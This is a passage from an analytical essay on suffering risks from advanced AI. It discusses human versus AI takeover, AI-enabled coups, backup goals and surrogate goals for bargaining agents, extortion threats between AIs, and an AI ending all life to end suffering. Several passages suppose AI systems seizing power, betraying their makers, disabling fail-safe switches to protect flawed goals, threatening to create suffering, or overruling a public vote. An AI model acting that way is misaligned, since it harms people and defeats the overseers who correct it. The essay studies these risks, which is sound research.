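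Their conclusion depends on letting the fanatic decide what counts as an improvement. If idealization instead means correcting all his factual mistakes, whether or not he wants this, it could remove the basis of his cruelty. A man who tortures heretics because he thinks God commands it may have no reason to continue once he stops believing in the command. But someone would have to impose this kind of idealization on him, and he wouldn't choose it if he controlled the AI.

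Developers could also give an AI written principles that don't depend on any user's wishes. Althaus and co-authors think this is safer if reasonable people choose the principles, but fanatics could take them from *Mein Kampf*. Whichever target developers choose, it still matters who controls the AI when its goals are set.

### Human takeover or AI takeover?

A small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Governments and armies normally depend on the cooperation of many people, but a group with very capable AI might need far fewer. Althaus and co-authors suggest that AI could make coups possible through sophisticated manipulation and with little bloodshed, which would also tempt people who would never start a violent coup. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a list of ways that AI could go very badly, puts concentration of power in a separate category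 from catastrophic misuse and loss of control, although the categories overlap.

Tom Davidson, who studies such seizures of power at the research group Forethought, compares them with a takeover by AI in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He starts by claiming that today's AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can watch AI systems closely in training and try to reward only good behaviour.

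The comparison should be between the humans and AIs that would take over, though, since most never would. A takeover by an AI suggests that its alignment training failed, while a takeover by a human suggests unusual ambition and perhaps dark traits. Davidson uses a graph to show how this can reverse the comparison. The invented numbers below illustrate the same point by scoring values on how good a future they would produce. Scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 50 for humans and 60 for AIs. AI scores vary widely (a standard deviation of 30) because nobody knows much about future AI systems' values.

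| Assumption about who takes over | Average human who takes over | Average AI that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Only those below 20, and humans vary little (standard deviation 10) | 17 | 6 |
| Only those below 20, and humans vary a lot (standard deviation 25) | 8 | 6 |
| Taking over has nothing to do with the quality of one's values | 50 | 60 |

Davidson thinks the assumptions in the first row are misleading. In his view, whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for laws and other people's rights, and only partly on their long-term goals. An AI could want good things for the world and still lack that respect, so an AI takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values. He also thinks humans differ greatly in how moral they are. Both points move the comparison towards the lower rows of the table.

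For suffering risks, the worst possible values matter more than the average. An AI with strange goals might waste the universe, but it would have no desire to punish anyone. Davidson thinks humans are more likely to do "literally evil things" out of sadism or revenge, and he connects this directly with suffering risks. He also sees some reason for hope about human rulers, since many cruel people are cruel because it is useful, and a secure ruler with unlimited wealth would have less use for cruelty. But security wouldn't remove sadism or the desire for revenge.

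Davidson argues that AI values would be fairly good because AI systems will care about things humans recognise and not about "alien stuff". He also argues that AI would not be vengeful, because an AI with alien values has no reason for revenge. The second argument is weaker the more human an AI's values are. Emergent misalignment adds to this worry, since language models that become misaligned often express contempt for people. Davidson's remaining defence is that developers will try not to reward such traits, but their success depends on their skill. He also concedes that future training may rely mostly on automated tasks, which would reward productivity more than kindness.

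An indifferent AI could also cause suffering through its workers and simulations. A human ruler with an aligned AI might be equally indifferent to their suffering, or might care enough to ask for designs that feel no pain. Davidson doesn't discuss this second possibility, which is a reason to prefer the human ruler.

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad, but he calls the essay a rough note and holds its conclusions with less confidence than usual. A LessWrong commenter who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk replied that the question was a common topic there, and recalled that several people had considered it and concluded that human takeover is probably better on average, for reasons the essay discusses. The commenter also pointed out that many readers had missed the word "might" in the title.

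The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Someone can think that human takeover is better on average, because most humans want happiness and friendship, and also that its worst cases are worse than anything an AI is likely to want. Given both beliefs, someone concerned mainly with suffering would fear human takeover more, while someone who also wants a flourishing future might fear AI takeover more. The two sides still disagree about how often people who seize power are sadistic or vengeful enough to keep hurting others after they have won, and evidence could settle that question.

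### Should misuse and misalignment be one class?

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act on their own, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful, and what happens next may look the same as when an AI decides to do it by itself.

Ngo gives technical examples. Companies need similar tools to monitor users and AI systems. Detecting an AI that is waiting for a chance to betray its makers is similar to detecting one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted to change its behaviour. A person can jailbreak an AI by sending it a message that gets it to do something harmful, and a rogue AI could do the same to another AI.

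He thinks the size of the group matters more for governance than who leads it. Freely available AI is a danger if terrorists might build biological weapons, but it might help everyone else defend themselves if the worst weapons come from states, which will have powerful AI anyway. He therefore defines a "misaligned coalition" as a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know whether its humans or its AIs are in charge, and he thinks they usually don't need to know.

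Many of the same measures help prevent takeovers by humans and by AI. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson writes that most of the ways humans could use AI to seize power apply almost unchanged to AI acting alone, and that the countermeasures overlap. These include audits for secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, and security against insiders who might tamper with training. A company can adopt them without knowing whether the threat will come from an employee or an AI.

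How much suffering a coalition causes after it wins depends heavily on who leads it. Suppose two coalitions gain control of a galaxy by the same methods, one led by an AI whose goal is to calculate pi and the other by a man who wants his enemies to suffer forever. The AI's coalition would cause suffering only if its workers or simulations can suffer, while the man's would cause it deliberately. Anyone estimating suffering would have to separate the two cases again.

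Some remedies also work only on human leaders or only on AI ones. Althaus and Baumann want cheat-proof tests for malevolent traits, which could help to keep dangerous people out of high office but would be useless for finding a misaligned AI. A fail-safe measure in an AI's goals does nothing about a principal who chose cruel goals and can remove the measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes policymakers as increasingly aware of misuse but less aware of misalignment. If a single heading covered both, they might go on thinking only of criminals and terrorists.

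Ngo's definition requires an illegitimate attempt to gain power, so its larger omission is harm caused by carelessness. It excludes a lawful company that runs suffering digital workers and an elected government that asks an AI to preserve the country's way of life, including its animal farms. Ngo didn't design the term for such cases, and a classification of suffering risks would need another class for them.

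Ngo's distinction between small and large groups is still useful for suffering. He associates small groups with the dangers of spreading AI widely and large groups with the dangers of concentrating it. When the people directing AI may be careless or cruel, concentrating it makes more depend on one person's character, as with the single ruler, while spreading it widely makes it almost certain that someone will be cruel, as with the private galaxies. If one authority enforced a rule on everyone, that would address the cruelty in the private galaxies, but it would also create the kind of power that a cruel ruler would want to seize.

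## AI as a safeguard against suffering

An authority strong enough to stop cruelty everywhere would be a prize for cruel people, but Sotala and Gloor think it may also be the only reliable protection. Their argument that a superintelligence could be a cure has four steps:

1. Competition and poor coordination push civilisations towards outcomes that almost nobody wants, and some of these contain enormous suffering.
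2. Only a singleton, a decision-maker with no rival, could reliably prevent them.
3. A superintelligence is the likeliest singleton.
4. A superintelligence aligned with human values would use its position to prevent suffering.

### Would the future go badly by default?

Technology has often given people new ways to cause suffering. Advances in seafaring enabled the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and industrial methods enabled factory farming. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), Sotala says he sees no consistent trend towards less suffering in world history.

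Sotala and Gloor also appeal to the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. A good outcome may require many things to go right, and one failure may spoil it. If a happy society needed ten independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all ten holding would be only about 35 per cent. They add that bad events tend to affect people for longer than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the benefit of a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

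These points make unhappy societies seem likely, but they are weaker evidence for astronomical suffering. Societies can repair a condition that has failed, and people adapt to hardship. Slum-dwellers in Calcutta, for example, reported being more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. Sotala and Gloor reply that someone can be satisfied with life and still have many painful feelings.

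Ben West argues in an essay that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". He thinks factory farms would disappear if growing meat without animals became cheaper, just as machines have reduced the demand for forced labour. West concedes that the desire for efficiency could also cause suffering, for instance in game worlds full of sentient characters. His argument is reassuring where the cheapest method is painless, but not where firms compete and anxious workers outperform happy ones. Nobody knows which situation will be more common.

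Shulman argues that if civilisations built computers optimised for pleasure or pain, even a slight bias towards kindness would make happiness outweigh suffering. This challenges the cure argument in a different way. Suppose a civilisation devotes 99 units of resources to ordinary lives that are slightly bad, and each unit produces one unit of suffering. It devotes one more unit to optimised computers, which produce 10,000 times as much feeling, 51 per cent of it pleasure and 49 per cent pain. The computers add 5,100 units of pleasure and 4,900 of pain, so the civilisation has more happiness than suffering, but about 50 times as much suffering as it would have without the computers.

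If Shulman is right, classical utilitarians have less reason to want a singleton, since uncoordinated kindness might be enough, while people who give priority to preventing agony have more.

### Does prevention need a single ruler?

People have sometimes stopped terrible practices without a world government. Separate states abolished the transatlantic slave trade, for example, through their own laws, treaties and naval patrols. Such measures can greatly reduce a practice even if some people evade them.

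Suffering risks are harder to control by treaty because, if computer minds can suffer, one person with the energy of a single star could cause astronomical suffering. If only one person in a billion wanted to do this, a world of eight billion would contain eight such people, and a treaty that stopped seven of them would still fail. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest if such power is widely available. If causing astronomical suffering takes the resources of a large state, a treaty among the large states might be enough.

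Distance would make it harder for the singleton to prevent atrocities. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ruler at one end could not respond to an atrocity at the other for a very long time. It would have to station copies of itself everywhere and rely on them to keep the same goals. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) also reports a worry from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld that an AI ruling everything near Earth might still fear competition from alien civilisations, and might hurry to build stronger successors before it could check that they shared its goals.

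The third step is only that a superintelligence is more likely than anything else to become a singleton, so a singleton could still be unlikely. If several superintelligences appeared at about the same time, the cure would depend on them reaching an agreement.

The weakest step concerns the AI's values. Sotala and Gloor write only that a ruling superintelligence "might" prevent suffering, depending on its values. Tomasik thinks human values will shape the future only if a singleton arises that isn't a blind optimiser, keeps its values through major changes to itself, and has designers who care about more than their own gain. He also rejects the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover moral truth and act on it. He doubts that such a truth exists, and points out that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

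Suppose a world without a singleton would contain 10 units of suffering. A compassionate singleton would reduce this to zero, while one with bad values, which nobody could resist, would raise it to 100. Creating a singleton then reduces expected suffering only if the chance that it is compassionate is above 90 per cent. If a bad singleton would raise suffering only to 20 units, a chance above 50 per cent is enough.

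### What would have happened otherwise?

Classifying an AI as a cause of suffering or a remedy for it also requires a view about what would have happened without it. In the example of the ruling AI whose makers told it never to interfere with nature, the wild animals on its million planets suffer a total of 100 units. The table compares this future with four others, using invented numbers.

| Alternative future | Suffering | What the AI did, by this comparison |
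|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever reaches the planets | 100 | Nothing |
| People reach the planets and help the animals | 30 | Caused 70 units by keeping people away |
| Competing settlers spread animals to more planets | 400 | Prevented 300 units |
| The same AI decides to help | 5 | Failed to prevent 95 units |

The AI behaves the same way in every row, so people who agree on all the facts about it can still disagree about whether to classify it as a cause of suffering or a safeguard against it. Sotala and Gloor's category of outcomes that a superintelligence could prevent uses the comparison in the last row, which is against what a well-designed AI could have done.

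Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, considers when failing to act counts as imposing a risk on someone. An inspector who skips an aeroplane's safety checks clearly imposes one, because the checks are the inspector's job. An adult who decides not to have a child doesn't seem to impose one, even if that child would have reduced some risks to others. Knutsson leaves open how much this difference matters.

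The inspector's case suggests testing whether someone has given an AI responsibility for preventing the harm. A superintelligence that had replaced every government would resemble the inspector, since nobody else could do the job. An AI that only translates documents would not be to blame for a war it might have helped to prevent. By this test, an AI becomes more responsible for suffering as it gains power, even if it never hurts anyone.

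### Backup goals and other fail-safe measures

Gloor counts a measure as fail-safe if an AI that has escaped control causes less suffering than it would have without the measure. By this definition, a fail-safe measure can succeed even if the future is terrible, as long as the future would otherwise have been worse.

Sotala and Gloor base one argument for such work on the maximin principle, under which people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom rejects maximin, arguing that if extinction is the worst that can happen and nobody can rule it out, the principle implies that everyone should enjoy the time that remains. Sotala and Gloor reply that some futures are worse than extinction, so maximin implies that people should avoid those. One can accept this correction without adopting maximin, which ignores how likely each outcome is.

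Their main example of a fail-safe measure is a backup goal. Developers would give the AI an ambitious main goal, a set of safety criteria and a simpler second goal. If the main goal failed the criteria, the AI would switch to the second one. Gloor names two difficulties. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the AI would have to switch goals when it should and not otherwise.

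The two difficulties are connected, because people who disagree about values will also disagree about how many false alarms to accept. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 possible AIs would have a disastrous main goal. The test catches 90 of them, but also stops 495 of the good ones (5 per cent). A good future is worth 100 points, the modest future under the backup goal is worth 10, and a disaster is worth minus *D*. The backup is worthwhile only if *D* is greater than 485, meaning a disaster is more than 4.85 times as bad as a good future is good. Someone who thinks nothing can outweigh torture would accept this test, while a classical utilitarian might want one with fewer false alarms.

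The criteria may also miss the worst failures. In the botched utopia, people in constant pain report that they are content, so a test based on their reports would never trigger the switch. An AI with a flawed main goal would also tend to protect that goal, so it might disable the switch. The test would therefore have to work before the AI became powerful enough to interfere, when developers know least about what it will do.

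#### Which goal should take over?

Sotala and Gloor warn against using suffering reduction as the backup goal if several superintelligences exist, because the others could control an AI with that goal by creating suffering or threatening to. The backup goal would also take over just when something had gone wrong, which might be a bad time to face rivals.

An AI might avoid this vulnerability to threats if it aimed only never to create suffering itself, without trying to reduce the suffering that others cause. A rival who threatened to torture people would have much less power over such an AI, since the AI would not be responsible for the torture. But it also would not stop cruel owners or competing firms from causing suffering, or help the animals on a million planets. An AI that cares about all suffering is vulnerable to such threats unless it has no rivals or can commit itself to ignoring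 threats.

Sotala and Gloor also suggest giving the AI the task of gaining time, so that people can solve the alignment problem more carefully. The aim is modest, but achieving it might require considerable power. To gain much time, the AI might have to stop every other project from building a superintelligence, which would make it close to a singleton.

Gloor also suggests that laboratories that take few precautions test early AI systems on "dummy goals". These would be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure progress, and they would lead to a tolerable future if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. This would be a small change for a laboratory, so even researchers who think such a jump very unlikely might agree to it. However, Gloor wrote this in 2016 and assumed that developers specify an AI's goal explicitly. Developers of today's language models mostly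 shape behaviour through training, and they can't be sure what goals result. The same problem affects backup goals, because developers would have to install two goals when they don't yet know how to install even one reliably.

Even if these proposals fail, avoiding the worst outcomes still requires less control over an AI than achieving a good future. Gloor infers that suffering-focused researchers can work on whichever type of AI is most likely to become superintelligent, even if it is hard to control fully. He adds that they must take care not to speed up that type's development.

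### Rescuing life on other planets

The most ambitious use of AI as a safeguard would be to help suffering beings on other planets. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, calls this a "cosmic rescue mission". In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce (2025) asks whether evolution has produced animals in agony elsewhere in the galaxy or its neighbourhood. He thinks human space travel on this scale is unrealistic, so only AI could reach any such animals.

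Pearce's plans for Earth show what a rescue might involve. AI would monitor every cubic metre of the biosphere with drones, satellites and sensors. Gene drives, which spread chosen genes through a wild population, would make animals happier and limit their numbers in place of starvation and predation. Geneticists would alter predators so that they ate plants. Animals would still respond to danger, but through what he calls "gradients of bliss" instead of pain. Pearce proposes starting with pilot studies and expects strong opposition from ecologists, ethicists and much of the public.

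Pearce leaves two questions about the rescuers unanswered. The first is whether they should change the life they find or end it, options he calls reprogramming and retirement. He says only that retirement is politically unacceptable. The second is how they would recognise a being that can suffer. Pearce believes that digital computers can never have experiences because they cannot combine separate processes into one unified experience. His rescuers would therefore have to identify suffering without having felt anything, using a physical sign that nobody has yet found. Alien bodies might also have little in common with any animal that scientists have studied.

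Tomasik is sympathetic to the idea but expects space travel to do more harm than good. Nobody has found alien life, and most of any that exists may resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want people to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to pay for intervention. People could also spread Earth's animals, which are known to be sentient, to planets that have no life. Small capsules that start life are easier to send than probes that can manage a whole ecosystem.

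Tomasik's most general objection is that a civilisation could use far more energy than life on a planet does. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a civilisation used all of a star's energy to run computers, and they produced even a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as wildlife does per unit of sunlight reaching its planet, the computers would cause about 2,000 times as much suffering as the wildlife. The rescuers could save every animal on the planet and still leave more suffering in the star system than before. He puts the chance that colonising space would increase total suffering at about 70 per cent.

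If Pearce is right that computers can't feel, this objection fails, because the extra computing adds no suffering. So their disagreement is largely about whether digital minds are possible. Even on Pearce's view, a rescue would make things better only if suffering aliens exist within reach, the rescuers can identify them, and settlers don't spread more wildlife than the rescuers save.

### Ending suffering by ending life

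Pearce's slides from a year later, *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (Pearce, 2026), describe a superintelligence that aims to abolish suffering as "a potential x-risk", meaning a threat to the existence of life. Reprogramming life and ending it would both stop suffering, and he asks what the difference is.

An AI that cared only about minimising suffering would have a reason to kill everything rather than reprogram animals. Suppose that reprogramming takes a century, during which animals experience 5 more units of suffering, and leaves a one in 1,000 chance that a painful form of life later evolves again and causes 10,000 units. The expected total is 15 units. If killing everything quickly causes 1 unit, the AI prefers to kill. It would do so even if the reprogrammed animals would be happy, because it gives happiness no weight. It would keep them alive only if it needed them or had some other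 reason to respect them.

An AI that controlled the fertility of every species would also avoid a problem facing people who want life to end voluntarily. Pearce notes that natural selection defeats campaigns against having children, because the next generation descends from people who ignored those campaigns.

Pearce's remedy is "high-tech Jainism", after the Indian religion that forbids harm to living beings. He wants law and computer code to protect the sanctity of all sentient life. He also hopes that people who no longer suffer will love life and want to protect it. A ban on killing may not be enough, because the system he proposes for controlling wild populations could end life without killing anyone, by stopping every animal from reproducing. The code would also have to protect the continuation of species, or at least the wishes of beings who want descendants.

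Ending all life to eliminate suffering would count as a success in terms of suffering risks, since an empty planet contains no suffering. A classification of suffering risks would therefore not list this outcome as a danger unless it also recorded what was destroyed to prevent suffering. An AI with the narrower goal of not creating suffering itself would have no reason to end life, because it would not be trying to reduce total suffering.

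Pearce also warns that an AI that maximises happiness might replace all existing life with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, addresses this risk. It argues that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which adds up happiness, subtracts suffering and gives no special weight to humans. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory would recommend giving the resources to AIs. The commentary discusses a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that imagines a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99 per cent of the resources and humans keep the rest. It warns that people who accept this reasoning might not insist on human survival if it conflicted with a much happier universe.

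Their evidence about what people at AI companies want is thin. It is mostly connections between company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally better. That is one person's estimate, and they concede that possibly none of the people they name want extinction.

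The commentary is more useful on the question of who decides. It describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarians release an AI to overrule the vote because they trust its judgement more. People who wanted to prevent suffering could reason the same way. Most people would find an AI that ended all life to end suffering even less acceptable than one that filled the universe with happiness. The commentary proposes that governments keep such views from guiding AI development, and that AI follow ordinary morality, including special concern for those close to us. This would make an AI less likely to sacrifice humans for strangers, but it could also make it less concerned about animals and unfamiliar minds, which many suffering scenarios involve.

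### Lowering one risk and raising another

Preventing extinction can raise suffering risks. In the podcast interview, Sotala imagines that a disaster is about to kill everyone and only an untested superintelligence could prevent it. People may think they have nothing to lose by switching it on. But if it has a 10 per cent chance of creating a good future, an 85 per cent chance of leaving an empty one with a value of zero, and a 5 per cent chance of creating a hellish one, switching it on is the better choice only if the hellish future is less than twice as bad as the good one is good. Sotala would prefer that people with different values work together on measures that reduce extinction risk or suffering risk without increasing the other.

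Knutsson reaches a similar recommendation without adding up good and bad. He argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent in order to give someone else what he calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. Driving a little too fast, which puts pedestrians at risk, may be right to get an injured person to hospital but not to increase someone's pleasure. Trying to ensure a huge, happy future population resembles the second case, because the people who would suffer if things went wrong are not the people who would have been happy. Knutsson concludes that people should try to prevent extinction only in ways that reduce the risk of large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it.

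A superintelligence built to prevent suffering is closer to the drive to hospital, since its purpose is to reduce something bad. The comparison holds only while the added danger is small, and an AI powerful enough to rule could endanger everyone. Knutsson puts more weight on preventing major wars, improving political institutions and encouraging compassion. He also wants to help victims of aggression defend themselves, which might discourage later wars. These measures don't depend on anyone designing a superintelligence correctly, or on people agreeing that happiness has positive value, a claim Knutsson doubts.

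The possibility of aliens complicates his conclusion. In *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (February 2021), the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that humanity could greatly increase suffering but could also greatly reduce it, mainly by preventing suffering that other civilisations would cause. If *N* civilisations together cause an amount *S* of suffering, and there is no reason to think humanity differs from the rest, its expected contribution is *S*/*N*. That average gives little information about the extremes. Similarly, a typical person adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but a successful campaigner may reduce it and a sadistic slaughterhouse worker may add far more than average. The Center still expects humanity's potential to increase suffering to be greater than its potential to reduce it, especially since there may be no other civilisations.

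Human extinction would therefore remove a possible source of relief from suffering as well as a possible cause of it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay on an effective altruism website, likewise argues that future agents might relieve suffering and that this is a reason to prevent extinction. But it gives little weight to the hope that humanity will survive, learn more and then choose well, because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents.

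Tomasik uses a simple model to test whether humanity should settle space to keep worse civilisations out. He assumes that humans would cause half as much suffering as aliens, and that there is an even chance of a rogue AI taking control of Earth's expansion and causing as much suffering as aliens would. The expected suffering from Earth's expansion is then 0.75 of the alien amount, so expansion reduces suffering only if there is more than a 75 per cent chance that aliens would otherwise settle the same region.

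The Center quotes an estimate by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that fits into this model. It depends on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours theories on which more observers exist. Under this assumption, other civilisations will already have settled 95 per cent of the reachable universe when humans or their AIs arrive. Humans would therefore affect only the remaining 5 per cent, which aliens would have about a 70 per cent chance of eventually reaching anyway. That is just below Tomasik's threshold, so settling it would slightly increase suffering. Settling it would instead reduce suffering if a rogue AI caused less than two thirds as much suffering as aliens, and aliens lost control to such AIs as often as humans do.

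The result is so close that small changes in guesses about aliens can change the conclusion about whether expansion helps. The Center therefore recommends improving human values and cooperation, which reduces the harm humans might do and makes them better rescuers if they expand. Making human survival or expansion more likely helps only if expansion reduces suffering overall, and otherwise does harm. The same reasoning applies to AI. Making a superintelligence more powerful increases both the suffering it could prevent and the suffering it could cause, while giving it better values helps however powerful it is.

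## Conflict between AI systems, and AI systems that suffer

Giving an AI good values may not be enough if several powerful AIs exist. Two companies could each build an AI that does exactly what its owners want, and the AIs could still fight because their owners want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI agents in general in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In other cases the AI itself suffers, perhaps because of the training that makes it safe. Both kinds of case are hard to place in schemes that classify risks by what a single AI wants and what it does to others.

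### How a threat to create suffering could pay

An AI that only wants to calculate pi has no interest in hurting anyone, but it might use suffering as leverage. Suppose it wants a galaxy that belongs to another AI, whose principals hate suffering. It threatens to fill a star system with suffering minds unless the other AI hands the galaxy over. The threat can work only because the other AI cares about the victims, as it also would if it had a backup goal of reducing suffering. Two AIs that only wanted to calculate pi might threaten to destroy each other's computers, but they would have no reason to threaten torture.

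If the compassionate AI gives up the galaxy, nobody is tormented. The suffering happens when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. Clifton (2020) describes the problem as a small game in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Each cell gives the target's payoff, then the threatener's.

| | Threat | No threat |
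|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses, and the threatener carries out any threat | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the target refuses, the threatener can either do nothing or lose 2 by carrying out the threat, which can no longer change the target's mind. A rational threatener would do nothing, and a rational target can work this out and refuse, so the threat is pointless.

A threatener that expects to meet many targets might carry out one threat so that later targets believe its threats. People also punish unfairness at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits. Clifton suggests that AI systems trained among other agents might acquire similar habits. An AI could also commit itself in advance by rewriting its own code so that it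 has to carry out the threat, and letting the target inspect the code. If the target believes the threat, the AI gains on average by making it as long as the target gives in more than two times in seven (about 29 per cent).

DiGiovanni adds that training might favour AIs that like to harm others, much as evolution may have favoured spite in humans. Such an AI would not need to commit itself in advance to carrying out a threat, because it would lose little or nothing by doing so.

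### Why capable agents might fail to make a deal

Clifton uses the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states go to war to explain why even highly intelligent AIs might not avoid outcomes that are bad for both of them. Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 100, A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. A expects to get 40 from fighting and B expects 20, so any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both than war. If they can't divide the territory, they could run a trusted simulation of the war and give the territory to the simulated winner, which avoids the losses from fighting.

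Private information can make such a deal impossible. If each side has secret weapons and believes that it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from war, and they can't both get 55 out of 100. They could solve this by telling the truth about their weapons, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Greater losses from war would also help. With losses of 30 each, both would expect 45 and could agree to split the territory equally. But these losses include only what A and B care about. If the war also created trillions of suffering minds that mattered to neither side, their suffering would give neither side a reason to settle.

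A deal can also fail because one side can't commit to keeping it. If A is growing stronger, B knows that A will have reason to demand more later, whatever it promises now. So B might attack while it still has a good chance of winning. AI systems could face this problem often if some of them improve much faster than others.

Being able to commit can be dangerous too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will win, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash. Clifton worries about "commitment races", in which AIs or their owners hurry to bind themselves to threats before their rivals do.

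In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while each loses 10 in a crash. If the drivers can't coordinate and each chooses at random with the probabilities game theory recommends, each drives on 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in 1 per cent of games. If each lost 1,000 in a crash instead, each would drive on once in 1,000 games, and they would crash once in a million. The expected loss from crashes would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per game, so worse threats make perfectly rational players safer. But if blunders cause a crash once in 10,000 games whatever the stakes, the expected loss from blunders rises from 0.001 to 0.1. The danger of a commitment race therefore depends on whether advanced AIs would make mistakes and whether they would bear the losses from a crash themselves.

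One remedy is for an AI to commit to carrying out its threat only if its rival rejects a particular division of the prize. If both AIs propose the same division, neither carries out its threat. Clifton calls this brittle, because one AI might consider equal shares fair while the other expects the stronger side to get more. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs trained separately by different laboratories might have incompatible standards of fairness, which is a reason for laboratories to coordinate. Copies of the same model might do better. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an AI facing a near-copy should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice.

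Hammond and colleagues review experiments that give some evidence that AI agents handle shared interests badly. In one, 15 language models had to share resources such as fish in a lake, and even the most advanced models avoided exhausting them only 54 per cent of the time. In another, language models ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start. Both studies date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. Neither involved threats to create suffering, and a model that starts a simulated war may be imitating war stories.

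### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposed a way to make failed threats harmless. An AI's owner gives it an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, that the owner doesn't care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Bob's agent may still give in, but if it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

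Clifton assumes that threatening the surrogate goal takes slightly fewer resources, so the threatener prefers to target it. The table uses Clifton's payoffs, with the added assumption that the target's AI gives in 60 per cent of the time.

| | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss if the AI gives in | 5 | 5 |
| Owner's loss if the AI refuses | 10 | 0 |
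| Threatener's gain if the AI gives in | 5 | 5 |
| Threatener's loss if the AI refuses | 2 | 1.9 |
| Threatener's average result | +2.20 | +2.24 |
| Owner's average result | −7 | −3 |

Both sides do better with the surrogate goal. In the galaxy example, the compassionate AI might treat wasting a star's energy as just as bad as using it to run minds in torment. If a threat failed and was carried out, it would then waste a star but have no victims. The idea resembles the decoy Yudkowsky considered for an AI whose goals might change sign, except that a surrogate goal protects against other agents rather than a programming mistake.

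Unlike a promise never to give in to threats, a surrogate goal takes nothing from the threatener, who therefore has no reason to resist it. But it doesn't prevent extortion. The owner in the example still loses 3 on average, and threats are worthwhile in slightly more cases than before, because the threatener now needs the AI to give in only about 27.5 per cent of the time.

The threatener must also believe that the AI cares about the surrogate. If it thinks the AI would give in to surrogate threats only half the time, its expected payoff from them is 1.55, and it goes back to threatening the real goal. A threatener that enjoys hurting people would also prefer the real goal. Clifton also warns that an AI might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second, with the threatener losing slightly less from a failed threat each time. If each new goal reduced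 that loss by 0.1, it would be down to 1 after ten of them, and the threatener would gain on average whenever the AI gave in more than 17 per cent of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its directory. It threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in one version and to burn the same amount of its own money in the other. A model that treats the threats alike should give in equally often in both versions.

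Two methods worked much better than explaining surrogate goals in the prompt. One was to train the model further on suitable answers. In the other, the model detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. Without the fresh conversation, the context would show that no real harm could follow, and the model might refuse more often. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. One check was whether the models started preventing people from burning money when there was no threat.

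These results show that a model can follow the rule in short written scenarios. They don't show that a surrogate goal would deflect real threats, because the scenarios fixed each threat in advance and no opponent could choose which one to make. The team trained GPT-3.5, fine-tuning it in April 2024. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to get sensible behaviour. An AI that reacts to threats so erratically would have trouble convincing anyone that it has a surrogate goal.

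### Where conflict fits in the classifications

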